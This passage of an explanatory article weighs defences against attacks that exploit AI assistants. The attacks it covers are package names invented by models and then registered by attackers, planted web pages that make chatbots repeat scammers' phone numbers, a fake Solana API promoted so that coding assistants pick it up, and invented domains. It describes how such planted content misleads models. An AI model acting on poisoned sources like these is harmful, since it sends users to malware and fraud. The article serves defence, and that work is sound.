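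A waiting period works only if somebody finds the malware before the period ends. The first PhantomRaven packages had been on npm since August 2025 when Koi Security reported them in October, so a one-week wait would not have been enough. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so those fixes need an exemption.

An internal registry of approved packages gives stronger protection. The company vets the packages and configures its installers to use only that registry. If a model invents a package name, the install fails even if an attacker has registered that name publicly. The registry must also include every package that the approved ones depend on, and someone has to handle requests for additions. A registry that automatically copies whatever people request from PyPI or npm doesn't give this protection.

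Asking a person to approve each install is a weaker defence unless the request shows more information than the npx prompt does. An agent could ask only about packages new to the company and show each one's publisher and age.

Isolation can limit the damage if a developer installs a malicious package. Park recommends running AI-suggested packages in a temporary container or virtual machine that resets after each run and can connect only to approved addresses. This should leave a malicious package with few passwords to steal and nowhere to send them. The danger returns when a developer moves the package into a real product, so Park recommends checking it thoroughly first.

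### Defences against planted pages

None of these package controls stops a chatbot from repeating a scammer's phone number. The closest equivalent to an approved list is a database of vetted, official business information. If a chatbot takes phone numbers only from such a database, as two search specialists urged Google to do, the false pages scammers publish don't affect the numbers it gives.

The database would have to stay current and keep out false submissions. It would also have to record when a company has no phone line, because a chatbot that finds a blank entry might go back to searching the open web. Official data can't settle questions such as which product is best or who bombed a building, because no single organisation has the right answer.

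For those questions, providers depend on ranking sources by credibility, but attackers can imitate credible sources. Netcraft describes a criminal who made a fake programming interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, that sent users' payments to the criminal's wallet. The criminal promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub projects, from accounts with detailed profiles and believable coding histories.

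According to Netcraft, most coding assistants already consider the credibility of the account behind a piece of code. Netcraft found at least five victims who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs of being written with AI coding tools, but this doesn't prove that an assistant suggested the fake interface.

A provider can also withhold an answer, as Perplexity did when a reporter asked for Emirates' phone number. How much this helps depends on where people look next, since an ordinary search may show them the same scammer's number. A refusal is more useful if it links to the company's own contact page, as long as the link is correct.

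Takedowns remove false pages, but attackers can often replace them quickly. Netcraft counted more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages aimed at cryptocurrency users on one publishing platform, GitBook. Removing pages one at a time is unlikely to keep up, so the platform would have to stop the accounts that create them.

In their statements about the false cruise-line numbers, neither Google nor OpenAI reported how often such numbers appeared in answers before and after the changes they described. Researchers could measure this by asking the same questions before and after a change. If 1.7% of answers contained a malicious link beforehand, as in Netcraft's 2026 test, researchers would need about 2,700 answers each time for an 80% chance of detecting a drop by half. Netcraft's test had 2,905 answers, so repeating it after a major change would be about enough.

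### Registering domains or watching them

Netcraft, which sells monitoring and takedown services, recommends them because brands can't register every variation a model might invent. But registration looks more practical than that in Netcraft's own test, where it found at most 28 available domains for 50 brands. Registering them all at $10 each would cost at most $280 a year.

Unit 42's list was far longer than Netcraft's, but its prompts were meant to draw out invented addresses. Netcraft tested only one family of models with a few simple questions, so ordinary users could probably encounter more invented addresses than it found. A bank could repeatedly ask several chatbots how to log in to its site and register any unowned domains that keep appearing.

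Netcraft's objection also applies to Unit 42's watch list, because a list of predicted domains will miss some variations. Missing one matters less with monitoring, since a security team can also search all new registrations for the brand's name without using a model. But a phishing site found this way may go on deceiving people until its host removes it or browsers block it, whereas attackers can't register a domain that the brand already owns for as long as the brand renews it. It therefore makes sense for brands to register the few domains that models repeatedly produce and monitor for the rest.

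### Who can act most cheaply

Blocking a known invented name at the registry usually takes the least work, because one block protects the users of every model. If a registry employee spent an hour on each of the 53 names from Churilov's original list that were still open to registration, that would take as long as 3,180 one-minute checks by developers. Far more people than that install packages from PyPI and npm.

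Employers are better placed to handle names nobody has predicted. A waiting period or an approved registry takes some work to set up and maintain, but it covers all of a company's developers and agents. Hobbyists can also use a waiting period, though few could run an approved registry.

Model providers can make their coding tools look up each package and show its age and publisher. This would reach many people who never change their installer's settings, but not those who run open models with other software. For phone numbers, search and chatbot companies can act most easily, since they choose which sources to use and already have business listings. Brands can most easily deal with invented domains that nobody owns yet.

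Users cannot realistically check every answer, but they know when they are about to read out a card number or enter a password. Looking up the company's contact details independently at that point takes about a minute and can catch a false number or address that everyone else missed.

The organisations that could act most easily often lose little when an attack succeeds, which may help explain why several of them treated reports of these problems as outside their security programmes. Large customers have some power to change this, for example by refusing to buy coding agents that can't be limited to the customer's own package registry.
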